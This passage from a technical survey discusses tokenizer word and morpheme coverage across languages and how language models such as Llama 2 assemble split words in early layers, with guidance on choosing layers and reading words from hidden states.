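Similar confusion surrounds BETO, a Spanish version of BERT from 2019. Its developers describe its tokenizer as BPE, but its configuration file specifies WordPiece, the algorithm that BERT uses, and the list of merges that a BPE tokenizer needs is missing. García-Sierra, Fernández-Pampillón Cesteros and Ortega-Martín (2024) noted this discrepancy in *Morphological Evaluation of Subwords Vocabulary Used by BETO Language Model* and concluded that the tokenizer is WordPiece, so the configuration file is a better guide than the developers' description.

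### Weighting the words by frequency

Although GPT-2's coverage is 2%, it keeps more than 2% of the words in a text whole, because the words it covers are mostly common ones, and common words make up most of any text.

Zipf's law gives a rough idea of the difference. According to this law, a word's frequency is proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the first and the tenth a tenth as often. If a tokenizer kept exactly the k most frequent words of a list of N, its frequency-weighted coverage would be

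(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k) / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N) ≈ (ln k + 0.58) / (ln N + 0.58)

For GPT-2, with k = 7,521 and N = 338,850, this is 9.50 / 13.31, or 71%. The figure is 73% for Llama 2 and 81% for Gemma 2. These estimates come from an idealized curve and assume that the tokenizer never splits a common word while keeping a rarer one whole, which real tokenizers sometimes do. Gemma 2 keeps almost four times as many words whole as GPT-2, but by this estimate that adds only about ten percentage points to its coverage of running text.

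A researcher can easily replace the estimate with an exact figure, because the web table used by Busigin and Pinter includes a frequency for each word. Adding up the frequencies of the single-token words and dividing by the total gives the weighted coverage of that web text. Frequencies from the texts in the experiment are better still, since a tokenizer that keeps most words in news whole may split many of those in a medical report.

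Measurements on real text show the same pattern. In Ács and colleagues' data, mBERT kept 86% of English words whole but only 33% of Finnish words.

### Dictionaries, spaces, capitals and inflections

John D. Cook ran a similar count over a conventional dictionary in his blog post *The difference between tokens and words*. He took the American English word list that comes with Linux, left out the possessives, and encoded every entry with the tokenizer of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which has 100,256 tokens. He found that 6,015 words took one token, 37,012 took two and 26,283 took three. The word that took the most tokens was "netzahualcoyotl", with eight.

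Cook doesn't give the total number of words in the list, but these three groups alone contain 69,310, so the tokenizer keeps less than 8.7% of distinct words whole (6,015 / 69,310). The average word in the list takes more than 2.29 tokens.

Cook found fewer whole words with GPT-4's tokenizer than Busigin and Pinter found with GPT-2's on web lists, even though GPT-4's has twice as many entries. His percentage, however, may be several times higher. The lists could explain both differences, because a dictionary excludes the fragments that inflate the count of whole words and the web strings that inflate the total. To compare two tokenizers, a researcher has to run both on the same list in the same way.

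The first step is to decide whether to test each word with a leading space. Cook's tokenizer, for example, has a single token for "trumpet" with a leading space, and a test that feeds in dictionary entries without spaces can miss such words. The test should include the space for words in the middle of sentences, but not for words that stand alone at the start of a prompt.

Capitalization matters most for names. GPT-2 encodes "France" as one token in the middle of a sentence, but if the word list is lower-cased, the test uses "france", which is a different string. How well known a name is also matters. In Cook's sentence "Chuck Mangione plays the flugelhorn", the tokenizer keeps "Chuck" whole and splits "Mangione" into "Mang" and "ione".

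A generous rule would count a word as whole if any of its four common forms (upper or lower case, with or without a leading space) is a single token. This rule is suitable for measuring what the vocabulary contains. But an experiment that relies on it must use a single-token form of each word, because the model may receive several tokens for the other forms.

Inflections affect the result modestly in English, where a regular verb has four forms, but largely determine it in Turkish, where suffixes attach to each other. For example, "evlerimizden" ("from our houses") consists of ev (house), ler (plural), imiz (our) and den (from). Turkish nouns therefore have far more forms than a vocabulary could hold, so many studies test lemmas, the forms that head dictionary entries.

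Even among lemmas, the share kept whole depends on which list is used. Altinok trained WordPiece tokenizers for Turkish with vocabularies of 2,000 to 128,000 entries. Those with 5,000 to 52,000 entries kept more than 95% of a list of common lemmas whole, but only 24% to 58% of a full list. Common lemmas would be expected to stay whole more often, but the exact figures are less certain because the paper's results conflict in places. For example, it reports a fertility below 1.2 for the 128,000-entry tokenizer, but elsewhere says that tokenizers of this size split text almost into single characters when trained on the two larger corpora.

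### Counting morphemes instead of words

Languages with many inflected forms have no complete word list, so some researchers measure the coverage of morphemes instead, using the same formula. Morphemes are the smallest parts of a word that carry meaning, such as "un", "happi" and "ness" in "unhappiness".

García-Sierra and colleagues tested BETO's tokenizer with lists of 61 Spanish prefixes, 175 suffixes and 5,000 stems. They also checked how often the tokenizer used the right morpheme as a token in a large set of words containing these morphemes.

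| Morphemes | Share in BETO's vocabulary | Share of words split with the right morpheme as a token |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 90.2% | 12.2% |
| Suffixes | 73.0% | 14.0% |
| Stems | 23.8% | 17.3% |

A tokenizer doesn't always use a suffix that is in its vocabulary. BETO has a token for the suffix -ción and uses it in "oscilación" (oscila + ción), but it splits "perduración" into perd and uración, which leaves the suffix inside a longer piece, and keeps "población" whole. In the Turkish results, the vocabularies contained 74% to 88% of the 200 most frequent suffixes, but only 18% to 33% of the suffixes' occurrences in words became separate tokens.

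García-Sierra and colleagues also report the reverse measure, which they call precision, and conclude from its low values that the tokenizer fails to learn Spanish morphemes. Only 0.18% of the entries in BETO's vocabulary are prefixes from the list. But the vocabulary has about 31,000 entries and the list has 61 prefixes, so even a vocabulary of that size containing every prefix would score 0.20%. The low number mostly reflects the length of the list. Their separate figures on how the tokenizer splits words are much better evidence for their conclusion.

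Only stem coverage seemed to depend on the amount of training text. García-Sierra and colleagues had earlier trained two tokenizers of the same size on 600,000 sentences, compared with BETO's 300 million, and these contained only 9% to 10% of the stems. Their coverage of prefixes and suffixes was almost the same as BETO's. Affixes are few and common, so a small text is enough to learn them. The texts also differed in kind, so their size may not explain the whole gap in stems.

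Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Komissarov (2026), in *SampoNLP*, varied the vocabulary size instead. They trained BPE tokenizers on the Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian Wikipedias and calculated two rates:

morpheme coverage = (reference morphemes with an entry in the vocabulary) / (all reference morphemes)

over-split rate = (morphemes that occur in words but never as a single token) / (morphemes that occur in words)

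In the table, each cell gives the coverage and then the over-split rate, in per cent.

| Vocabulary | Finnish | Estonian | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 7.9 / 79.0 | 11.3 / 65.8 | 25.2 / 67.7 |
| 32,000 | 12.2 / 69.1 | 16.5 / 53.7 | 45.0 / 46.1 |
| 128,000 | 19.1 / 61.6 | 23.0 / 47.9 | 69.2 / 33.3 |
| 240,000 | 23.4 / 60.0 | 26.2 / 46.2 | 78.4 / 31.9 |

The two rates don't add up to 100% because they have different denominators. The over-split rate leaves out morphemes that don't occur in any of the test words. It's also a lenient measure of use, since a morpheme doesn't count as over-split if it appears as a token in even one word.

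Larger vocabularies help in all three languages, with diminishing returns. Going from 128,000 to 240,000 entries lowers the over-split rate by less than two percentage points in each. To choose a size, Chelombitko and colleagues combine the rates into one score:

score = 1 − √((1 − coverage)² + (over-split rate)²) / √2

A perfect tokenizer would score 1. With a vocabulary of 240,000 entries, the Hungarian tokenizer scores 1 − √(0.216² + 0.319²) / √2, or 0.73. Based on the shape of the curves, the paper recommends 80,000 to 128,000 entries for Hungarian and Estonian and 80,000 to 150,000 for Finnish. One weakness of the score is that it usually penalizes a tokenizer in both terms for a morpheme missing from its vocabulary.

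Chelombitko and colleagues also conclude that BPE is fundamentally unsuited to Finnish. The evidence for this is weaker, because it depends on reference lists compiled by a program. The program takes the stems and affixes in spell-checking dictionaries and gives each string a score of one divided by its length. It then lowers the score of any string that can be built from shorter, higher-scoring ones, repeats this until the scores settle, and keeps the strings above a cut-off. This reduced 499,647 candidates to 3,850 for Finnish, and 103,317 to 3,189 for Hungarian. They don't claim that all the remaining strings are true morphemes. If the Finnish list contains more accidental strings than the Hungarian one, Finnish coverage will look worse for that reason alone. The trend within each language is more reliable, because the list stays the same.

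### Coverage on new text

Coverage also depends on whether it is measured on the text that supplied the vocabulary. Altinok examined this with whole-word vocabularies, which contain the K most frequent words of a training text and treat every other word as unknown. If K is large enough to include every training word, coverage of the training text is 100%. Coverage of a separate test text stays lower, because some of its words never occur in the training text.

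Below that limit, the pattern varied between datasets. In sentences labelled for named entities, coverage of the test text rose more slowly with K than coverage of the training text. In a smaller set of sentences labelled for grammaticality, test coverage rose faster than training coverage at first, then levelled off at around 95%. A short test text can consist largely of common words, so a small vocabulary may cover it well. Coverage falls short only once the remaining words are ones the vocabulary can't contain.

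A sub-word tokenizer splits an unfamiliar word instead of losing it. The share of words it keeps whole is likely to be higher in its own training text, or in a general web list, than in specialized text, so the count should use a sample of the text under study.

High coverage doesn't guarantee a better model. In Altinok's experiments with whole words, accuracy on film-review sentiment rose from 69% to 85% as coverage increased from 50% to about 80%, then stopped improving. The score on named entities stayed near 0.5 out of 1 as coverage increased from 75% to 100%, while a character-level model reached 0.70.

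Antall and Saha found that whether splitting words more finely helped or hurt depended on the language. They trained small models with the same number of parameters to recognize named entities, using BPE tokenizers with different fertilities. For Amharic, doubling the fertility improved the score by 7.7 points out of 100. For Hausa, every increase lowered the score, by up to 10.7 points. The models had only about a million parameters, so larger ones may behave differently, but the results are a good reason not to treat coverage as a measure of tokenizer quality.

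### How low coverage hides an effect

If a method can affect only some words, averaging its effect over all words dilutes the result. Antall and Saha derived a simple formula for this dilution in their work on Amharic translation.

Amharic builds many words by inserting vowels into a root of consonants. The root s-b-r, for example, gives säbbärä ("he broke") and säbari ("breaker"). Antall and Saha built a tokenizer that gives the root its own token, and compared it with a control in which the roots were scrambled, so that unrelated words shared a root token. When their program found no root for a word, both versions used the same ordinary sub-word tokenizer, so these words could not contribute to the difference between the versions.

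Coverage here means the share of words in a sentence that have a root analysis, not the share that the tokenizer keeps whole. If c is that share and θ is the average effect on an analysed word, then

expected difference for the sentence = θ × c

and the difference over the whole test set is θ times the average coverage. This assumes that the sentence score is an average over words, that words without an analysis have no effect, and that θ is the same whatever the length of the sentence and whichever other words have an analysis.

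The average coverage in Antall and Saha's second translation experiment was 0.37. If the smallest overall difference the experiment can detect is 0.2 points, the effect per analysed word must be at least 0.2 / 0.37, or 0.54 points, compared with 0.2 points at full coverage. Finding no difference at low coverage is therefore weak evidence that the method does nothing. For this reason, they drew no conclusion from their first translation experiment, which showed almost no difference between real and scrambled roots.

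With θ estimated at 0.57 from individual sentences, the formula predicted an overall advantage of 0.21 points for real roots over scrambled ones, and the measured advantage was 0.19. It worked about as well for a control that shuffled the roots among all words (0.28 predicted, 0.29 measured). For a control that shuffled them only among words of similar frequency, it predicted 0.44 but the measured value was 0.62, so at least one assumption failed there. All the translation systems were poor, and the formula is best used as a rough guide.

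The experiment also shows why it matters which coverage figure goes into the formula. The program found roots for 61% of the distinct words in the translation data, but for only 37% of the words in an average test sentence. Weighting by frequency lowered coverage here, probably because many of the most common words are short function words without the usual kind of root. In contrast, weighting normally raises the share of words that a tokenizer keeps whole.

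The same arithmetic applies to a readout that can name only single-token words. Llama 2 keeps 2.6% of the distinct words in the web list whole, so averaging the readout's score over the full list shrinks any improvement by a factor of 38. On running text with 80% coverage, the factor is only 1.25. Researchers can avoid this dilution by reporting results separately for single-token and multi-token words, with the number of each. Readers can then work out the average for their own texts.

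## Choosing where in the model to read a word

To read a split word from a model, a researcher has to choose a token position and a layer. Only the last sub-word position can combine information from the whole word, and experiments on Llama 2 and other models confirm that the whole word is usually represented there. The right layer depends on the model, the number of tokens in the word and the readout method. Layer numbers here start from zero, so Layer 1 is the second layer.

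### Telling words from nonwords

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether Llama 2 7B represents a series of tokens differently when the tokens spell a real word. They took 10,000 multi-token words from a corpus of Gutenberg books, of which 53% had two tokens, 37% had three and the rest had four. They made nonwords by shuffling tokens between words, but kept each token in its usual position so that a classifier couldn't spot nonwords by a misplaced suffix. For example, "ing" comes from the end of "directing", so it could only end a nonword.

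Their classifier was a nearest-neighbour probe. It stored the hidden states of 80% of the items with their labels, and gave each new hidden state the most common label among the four stored states closest to it. At the last sub-word position, its accuracy started near chance, rose steeply from layer 2 to layer 6, peaked at 89% at layer 13 and fell slightly after layer 20. The pattern was the same in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Yi 6B.

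Kaplan and colleagues tested the probe at the second-to-last token of words with three or more tokens to check whether it was only detecting familiar token sequences. Accuracy there reached only 61%. The first two tokens of a real word also occur together often, so familiarity should have helped there too. The control isn't perfect, because the last position gives the probe one more token of evidence and an unfinished word can still continue in several ways.

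The probe's errors suggest that the model recognizes common words better than rare ones. The probe classified "Unitarianism" as a nonword, and it classified some nonwords that resemble real words, such as "nonwith" and "quadruropic", as real. Some labels are also doubtful, since "killy" was labeled as a real word.

### Attention first, then the MLP

To find out how the word reaches the last position, Kaplan and colleagues took 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia articles and compared the attention from the second token to the first with the attention from a single-token word to the token before it. The second token of a split word attended significantly more to the preceding token than a single-token word did in Layers 1 and 2, but less in Layers 3 to 17. Later layers showed no consistent pattern. This suggests that the last token collects information from the rest of the word in the early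 layers, although attention weights alone don't show whether the model uses that information.

They then compared the vector that each MLP adds to the hidden state with the rows of the input embedding matrix. The paper's introduction reports that an MLP update promotes the full word in 85% of cases, but the detailed results give 70%, for single-token words that a spelling mistake had split, such as "develoment". In those results, 85% is the share of words recovered before an ablation, so 70% is the safer figure. The updates matched the word a few layers before the hidden state did.

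An ablation removes part of a model's computation to see what depends on it. Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and zeroed the MLP updates that matched the full word, which affected about 5% of layers. The share of words they could recover from the hidden state fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random updates had little effect.

When asked for the capitals of countries, the model answered 95% correctly with the country names intact and 88% with the names split in two. Removing random MLP updates lowered accuracy on the split names to 74%, and removing the updates that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The model therefore depends on these matching updates both to use the word and to represent it in a form researchers can read.

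### Canonicity and splits that fail

Busigin and Pinter needed a score for how well a model assembles each individual word. They called it canonicity. It compares the hidden state at the last sub-word position of an artificially split word with the hidden state of the same word as a single token:

canonicity = (h_split · h_single) / (‖h_split‖ × ‖h_single‖)

This is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Both vectors come from the second-to-last layer, Layer 30 in Llama 2 7B. The last layer is less suitable because it reshapes the hidden state to predict the next token.

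Canonicity also predicts the model's behavior. In the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity (0.97 on average), the model's top next-token prediction matched its prediction after the single-token form 78% of the time. In the lowest fifth (0.65 on average), they matched only 24% of the time.

The same word can succeed or fail depending on where it is split. "Advanced" is a single token in Llama 2, and Busigin and Pinter compared two ways of splitting it:

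- **ad + vanced** works. The next-token probabilities are almost the same as for the single token, with a KL divergence of 0.05 (identical distributions would score 0). Likely continuations include "technology" and "manufact", the beginning of "manufacturing".
- **advance + d** fails. The model predicts "raft" and "iet", which would complete "draft" and "diet". It treats the "d" as the start of a new word, even though the token has no boundary mark.

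They give five more examples, chosen from the words with the largest differences between their best and worst splits:

| Word | Good split | Canonicity | Bad split | Canonicity | Predictions after the bad split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| shown | sh + own | 0.96 | show + n | 0.29 | ights, roll, eth |
| median | med + ian | 0.92 | media + n | 0.26 | ation, in, ama |
| gender | g + ender | 0.98 | ge + nder | 0.36 | 8, k, - |
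| cried | c + ried | 0.92 | cr + ied | 0.29 | ie, it, e |
| corpor | cor + por | 0.95 | corpo + r | 0.33 | ison, lub, lre |

Splitting a word at a meaningful boundary doesn't guarantee success. "Show + n" fails even though it separates the verb from its ending, while "sh + own" works despite ignoring the word's structure. Four of the six bad splits, counting "advance + d", end in a single letter, which could begin many other words. But splits ending in "nder" and "ied" also fail, so the length of the last token isn't the only factor.

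Natural splits can also end in a single letter, as when Llama 2's tokenizer splits "Hawaii" into ▁Hawai and i. But that split occurred throughout the model's training, whereas advance + d would rarely if ever have occurred, so the model may handle "Hawaii" much better.

Canonicity measures agreement with the model's representation of the single token. A model could represent a split word in some other usable form, so a low score doesn't prove that the model has lost the word.

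### Separating attention from the MLP

Busigin and Pinter tested attention and the MLP separately, using pairs of split words that share a token. Each pair has one split with high canonicity and one with low canonicity.

When two words share their last token, as in po + or (0.91) and err + or (0.48), the last position starts with the same vector in both runs. Any difference there must come from the first token, through attention. When two words share their first token, as in fo + lder (0.94) and fo + od (0.51), attention brings almost the same information to the last position, so the difference must come from how the model processes the second token. Over 6,000 pairs of each kind were collected for Llama 2 7B.

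They then patched one component's output at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word:

gap closed = (patched − failed) / (successful − failed)

All three terms are similarities to the single-token form of the *successful* word. For pairs with the same last token, the failed runs averaged 0.44 and the successful ones 0.91. Copying the Layer 1 attention output raised the failed runs to 0.69, closing 53% of the gap ((0.69 − 0.44) / (0.91 − 0.44)). No other single component at any layer closed as much. The best MLP, at Layer 2, closed 28%.

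For pairs with the same first token, the Layer 1 attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while the Layer 1 MLP output closed 53%. Attention therefore carries information about the first token to the last position, and the MLP combines it with the last token.

Two checks support this account. Copying the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. Busigin and Pinter also tested pairs of ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat". On a measure that works for both kinds of pair, the attention patch closed 6% of the gap for the ordinary sequences and 51% for split words, so the effect is largely specific to assembling words.

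The patches also changed the model's predictions. The failed runs gave the same top next token as the successful word's single-token form 3.5% of the time before the attention patch and 27.6% of the time after it. The successful splits did so 60.4% of the time.

Three attention heads account for most of the attention effect. Patching head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7%, but patching all three closes 39%. Their output has an average cosine similarity of only 0.05 with the embedding of the full word, so reading the attention output alone would probably not reveal the word. The full hidden state after the MLP is a better place to read it.

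### Words with more than two tokens

Words with more tokens take more layers, but the increase is small after the third token. Busigin and Pinter artificially split single-token words into up to six tokens and paired words that differed only in the first token, such as ant + ic + ipa + tion and part + ic + ipa + tion. They then copied the whole hidden state at the last position from the successful run into the failed one, one layer at a time. In Llama 2 7B, this closed 80% of the gap by Layer 2 for two-token words, Layer 5 for three-token words and Layer 6 for six-token words.

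The distance from the differing token to the end of the word also matters. When three-token words differed only in the middle token, the patch reached 80% at Layer 3 instead of Layer 5.

Part of the delay comes from information travelling through the positions in between. To show this, Busigin and Pinter replaced the hidden states at the middle positions of successful words with those from failed words. Both sets of words had the same tokens there, so the replacement could only change what those positions had picked up from the first token. In five-token words, each middle position mattered for two or three layers, and this range of layers moved about one layer deeper with each position.

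Replacing all the middle positions together lowered canonicity at the last position by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. The drop in five-token words was 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately, so the middle positions can partly make up for one another. Most of the signal survived, which suggests the last position also gets information directly from the first token.

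### Depth in different models

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all 12 models they tested, but the number of layers involved varied a lot. They link this variation to positional encoding, which is how a model represents the order of its tokens. Models with *learned absolute* positions add a trained vector for each position in the text to the embedding of the token there. Rotary position embedding (*RoPE*) instead rotates the query and key vectors so that attention depends on the distance between tokens. *ALiBi* lowers the attention scores of tokens that are further away.

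The table gives the first layer at which patching the hidden state at the last position closes at least 80% of the gap.

| Model | Positions | Number of layers | Two tokens | Three tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | RoPE | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | RoPE | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RoPE | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | RoPE | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | RoPE | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
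| Pythia 6.9B | RoPE | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT 1.3B | Learned | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Large | Learned | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter report that two-token words take 1 to 5 layers in RoPE models and 5 to 10 in models with learned positions. Four-token words take until Layer 5 or 6 in the RoPE models and until Layers 11 to 17 in the models with learned positions.

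Model size doesn't explain the difference. GPT-J is the most useful comparison because it uses the same tokenizer as the five models with learned positions and still finishes early. Like GPT-Neo, it was trained on a text collection called the Pile. But the models differ in more than positional encoding, so another design choice could be responsible. The GPT-Neo result is also less certain. Its canonicity scores varied so little that Busigin and Pinter accepted pairs with a difference of only 0.05, compared with 0.30 for Llama 2.

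They suggest that a RoPE model can attend directly to the preceding token, whereas a model with learned positions first has to work out which token that is. They haven't tested this explanation, and findings on the smallest GPT-2 complicate it. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, studied its first attention layer directly from the weights, without running the model on any text. In GPT-2, the vector that enters this layer is the sum of a token embedding e and a position embedding p. Ignoring rescaling and bias terms, the attention score from token i to an earlier token j therefore expands into four parts:

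(e_i + p_i) W (e_j + p_j)ᵀ = e_i W e_jᵀ + p_i W p_jᵀ + e_i W p_jᵀ + p_i W e_jᵀ

W combines the head's query and key matrices. The first part depends only on the two tokens, so Kamoda and colleagues could calculate it for every pair in the vocabulary. For the token "iens", head 7 gives its highest score to "sap" with a leading space, which completes "sapiens", and its second highest to "Al", which completes "Aliens".

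They compared these scores with the pairs of neighbouring tokens that occur in web text. Head 7 had an average AUROC of 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the pairs include names such as "Peter Jackson", so the head isn't limited to pieces of a single word.

The parts of the score that depend on position favour nearby tokens, so GPT-2's first layer already combines this preference with one for tokens that belong together. But in GPT-2 Large and XL, copying the Layer 1 hidden state closes only 2% of the gap, and copying doesn't close 80% until Layer 7. If the larger models resemble the small one, attention favours the right tokens several layers before the model assembles the word. Kamoda and colleagues examined only the first layer, and they don't explain how the model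 avoids joining neighbouring words that are already complete.

*Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that depth also varies among three newer models, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers fed the models questions one character at a time. At each layer, they compared the hidden states with the input embedding matrix and took the five best matches at every position. Their recovery score is the share of the question's normal tokens that appear among these matches at any position.

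On a set of school science questions, the best layer recovered 97% of the tokens in Gemma, 70% in Llama and 54% in Qwen. Gemma recovered most of them in early layers, while Llama recovered about a quarter early and most of the rest in the middle to late layers. Yang and colleagues got similar curves when they split the normal tokens at random instead of into characters. All three models use RoPE, so positional encoding alone doesn't determine where a word becomes readable.

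Blocking attention between characters of the same token in the first five layers lowered recovery in all three models. Yang and colleagues also removed the direction associated with each token from the hidden states. This made the models' answers much worse when the removal started at an early layer, but made little difference when it started at a late one. In Llama, many words therefore become easiest to read at layers where the model no longer needs them to answer the question.

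### Does the MLP retrieve the word or compose it?

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLPs as retrieving whole words from an "inner lexicon" stored in their weights. Busigin and Pinter instead argue that the Layer 1 MLP composes the word continuously from the last token and the signal from attention.

Their main evidence against retrieval comes from multiplying the Layer 1 MLP's output at the last position by a factor between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at a factor of 0 to 0.95 at the normal factor of 1, then declined. They conclude that a lookup of discrete entries would have produced a sudden jump.

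This test doesn't rule out retrieval, because it changes the strength of the MLP's output after any lookup has already happened. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0), the MLP retrieves the stored vector (0, 1), and the full word is (1, 1). Multiplying the retrieved vector by a factor α gives (1, α), with these similarities to the full word:

| α | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.71 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.86 |

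The similarity rises and falls smoothly even though the vector came from a lookup. This example leaves out the later layers, but it shows that a smooth curve is consistent with both explanations. A better test would be to gradually increase the attention signal going *into* the MLP and check whether the output changes smoothly or jumps.

The evidence for retrieval has a similar weakness. Kaplan and colleagues chose which MLP updates to remove by comparing them with the word's embedding, then used the same kind of comparison to check whether the word was still there. Some of the drop from 85% to 18% therefore comes from the method itself. The test with capital cities avoids this problem and shows that the updates matter. But the MLP's output would contain the word under both explanations, so we can't use this test to choose between them either.

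Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, looked for composition differently. They took 3,432 English words that six models all store as single tokens and that can also be spelled with two shorter tokens. They ran the two tokens through the model separately, added the resulting vectors, and rotated the sums to align them with the whole-word vectors. They fitted the rotation on 2,745 of the words and used the other 687 to test how often the whole-word vector closest to the rotated sum was the right one.

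Adding the vectors worked better than multiplying or subtracting them. In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, the sums matched the whole words well at all depths. In Falcon and Qwen2.5, the match weakened in later layers. In Llama 3 and 3.1, the sums matched moderately at the embedding layer and almost not at all after it. When Peng and colleagues fed both tokens to the model together before adding the vectors, the sums also matched well in the middle layers of the Llama models.

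They suggest that the Llama models may rely more on memorization. But when both tokens are in the same input, the second token's vector can contain the assembled word whether the model retrieved it or composed it. Their comparison of word types is more informative. A simple sum matched better for words with meaningful parts, such as "prepared" and "hotpot", than for root words, such as "dog" and "progress".

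Both cases must involve some memory. The meanings of "po" and "or" don't lead to "poor", so the model must have learned that they spell it. Kaplan and colleagues also call their lexicon "soft", because several vectors can combine to form a word and the same word may be stored in more than one layer. The two views are therefore closer than the words "retrieval" and "composition" suggest, and the evidence so far doesn't show which is right. Both place the assembled word at the last sub-word position after the early MLPs, so the choice of where to read it is the same either way.

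### Predicting failures from an early layer

Since a word can fail to assemble, it would help to detect failures before trying to read it. Busigin and Pinter trained a simple linear probe to do this. They took the fifth of split words with the highest canonicity and the fifth with the lowest, averaged the early hidden states of each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

d = (mean of successes − mean of failures) / ‖mean of successes − mean of failures‖

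A word's score is the dot product of its hidden state with the vector d, and a higher score predicts success. The hidden state comes from the layer at which patching closes 80% of the gap, which is layer 2 for two-token words in Llama 2.

The probe had an AUROC of 0.94 on words without context and 0.97 on words in Wikipedia sentences. With shuffled labels, the AUROC fell to chance. A probe trained on isolated words also worked on new words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91, but it did worse at deeper layers, where the hidden state contains more of the context. Across the 12 models, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences.

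These figures exclude the middle 60% of words, which are the hardest to classify, so the probe would do worse on an unselected list. Its labels also depend on canonicity, which only words with a single-token form can have. A researcher could apply the probe to multi-token words but could not directly check its accuracy on them.

### A rule for choosing the position and layer

The two 2026 studies, by Busigin and Pinter and by Yang and colleagues, tested only artificial splits. Their layer numbers may not carry over to words that the tokenizer always splits, because the model has seen those splits in training. The best direct evidence on such words is Kaplan and colleagues' 2024 work, and the middle layers where their probe separates words from nonwords are a useful guide. A reasonable procedure combines both kinds of evidence:

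1. Read at the word's last token.
2. Use the depth table to choose the first layer to try. A four-token word in Llama 2 has mostly come together by Layer 5, so earlier layers are unlikely to work. In GPT-2 XL, the equivalent is Layer 17. For a model that isn't in the table, start near the beginning and test every layer.
3. Continue well past that layer, because a word can be present before a particular readout can identify it. With Llama 2, Kaplan and colleagues' readouts worked best around layer 15 for artificial splits but at layers 5 to 7 for multi-token words. Leave out the last few layers, where the hidden state mainly represents the next token.
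4. Test the readout on a few hundred single-token words, artificially split into the same number of tokens as the words under study. Choose the layer with the best results and confirm it on other words. If possible, also test it on familiar multi-token words whose identity is known from the text.
5. Use that layer for all the words in the study. Searching every layer for each word and counting any match as a success makes the method look more accurate than it is.
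6. When a reading fails, look at the model's next-token predictions after the word. If they would turn the last token into a different word, as "raft" does with "d", the model probably hasn't assembled the word, and changing the layer is unlikely to help.

Hugging Face's software stores the embedding as entry 0 in its list of hidden states, so Busigin and Pinter's Layer 5 is entry 6.

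## Reading a split word out of a hidden state

After choosing a position and a layer, a researcher has one vector and wants to identify the word it represents. If the word has its own vocabulary entry and the researcher split it artificially, they can compare the vector with that entry. A multi-token word has no entry of its own, so the researcher has to get the model to generate it token by token.

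### Matching the vector with the input embeddings

Kaplan and colleagues took single-token words of more than three characters from a collection of Wikipedia articles and split each one at random into two to five tokens. They fed the model the split word after the 100 tokens that came before it in the article. At every layer, they compared the hidden state at the word's last token with every row of the input embedding matrix. If "cats" is split into "ca" and "ts", for example, the readout is correct when the best match among Llama 2's roughly 32,000 rows is the row for "cats".

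They used the input matrix because the output matrix scores the next word. In "the cats sleep", a good prediction at "ts" gives "sleep" a high score and "cats" a low one. The input row for "cats" is the vector the position would have started from if "cats" were a single token. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so traces of the starting vector can remain for many layers. When "cats" is split, the model never receives this row, so a match between the row and the hidden state suggests that the model has produced a similar vector from the pieces. In a model that uses the same matrix for input and output, a match could be either the current word or the predicted one.

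The comparison can use a dot product, as the logit lens does, or cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the lengths of the vectors. The two measures can rank words differently. If the hidden state is (3, 4), the row for "cats" is (0.6, 0.8) and the row for "dogs" is (0, 1.5), then "dogs" has the higher dot product (6 versus 5) but "cats" has the higher cosine similarity (1 versus 0.8). Kaplan and colleagues tried both measures on words ending in "ing", "ion" and "est" and got nearly identical results.

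In Llama 2 7B, the readout identified more than 80% of the split words at layer 15, the best layer. Random guessing would succeed about once in 32,000 attempts. Leaving out the preceding 100 tokens lowered accuracy only slightly, so the model wasn't mainly predicting the words from their context.

The readout did worse on misspelt words. Kaplan and colleagues swapped, deleted or inserted a letter, which usually makes the tokenizer split the word. For example, "develpoment" becomes de, vel, p and oment. The readout found the correctly spelled word about 40% of the time at the best layer. Part of this drop comes from the scoring, which would count a hidden state that accurately represented the misspelling as a failure.

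### Asking the model to repeat the word

For multi-token words, Kaplan and colleagues used a technique that Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Patchscopes*. It is a form of activation patching in which the second run uses a prompt designed to make the model put the vector's content into words:

h*(position i*, layer l*) ← f( h(position i, layer l) )

The starred symbols refer to the second run. The function f can convert the vector to a different format, but here it leaves the vector unchanged.

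Kaplan and colleagues used the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". For "unhappiness", the procedure is:

1. Run the model on a text that contains the word, which the tokenizer splits into un, h and appiness.
2. Save the hidden state at "appiness" after one layer, such as layer 5.
3. Start a new run on the repeat prompt, and replace the input embedding of X with the saved vector.
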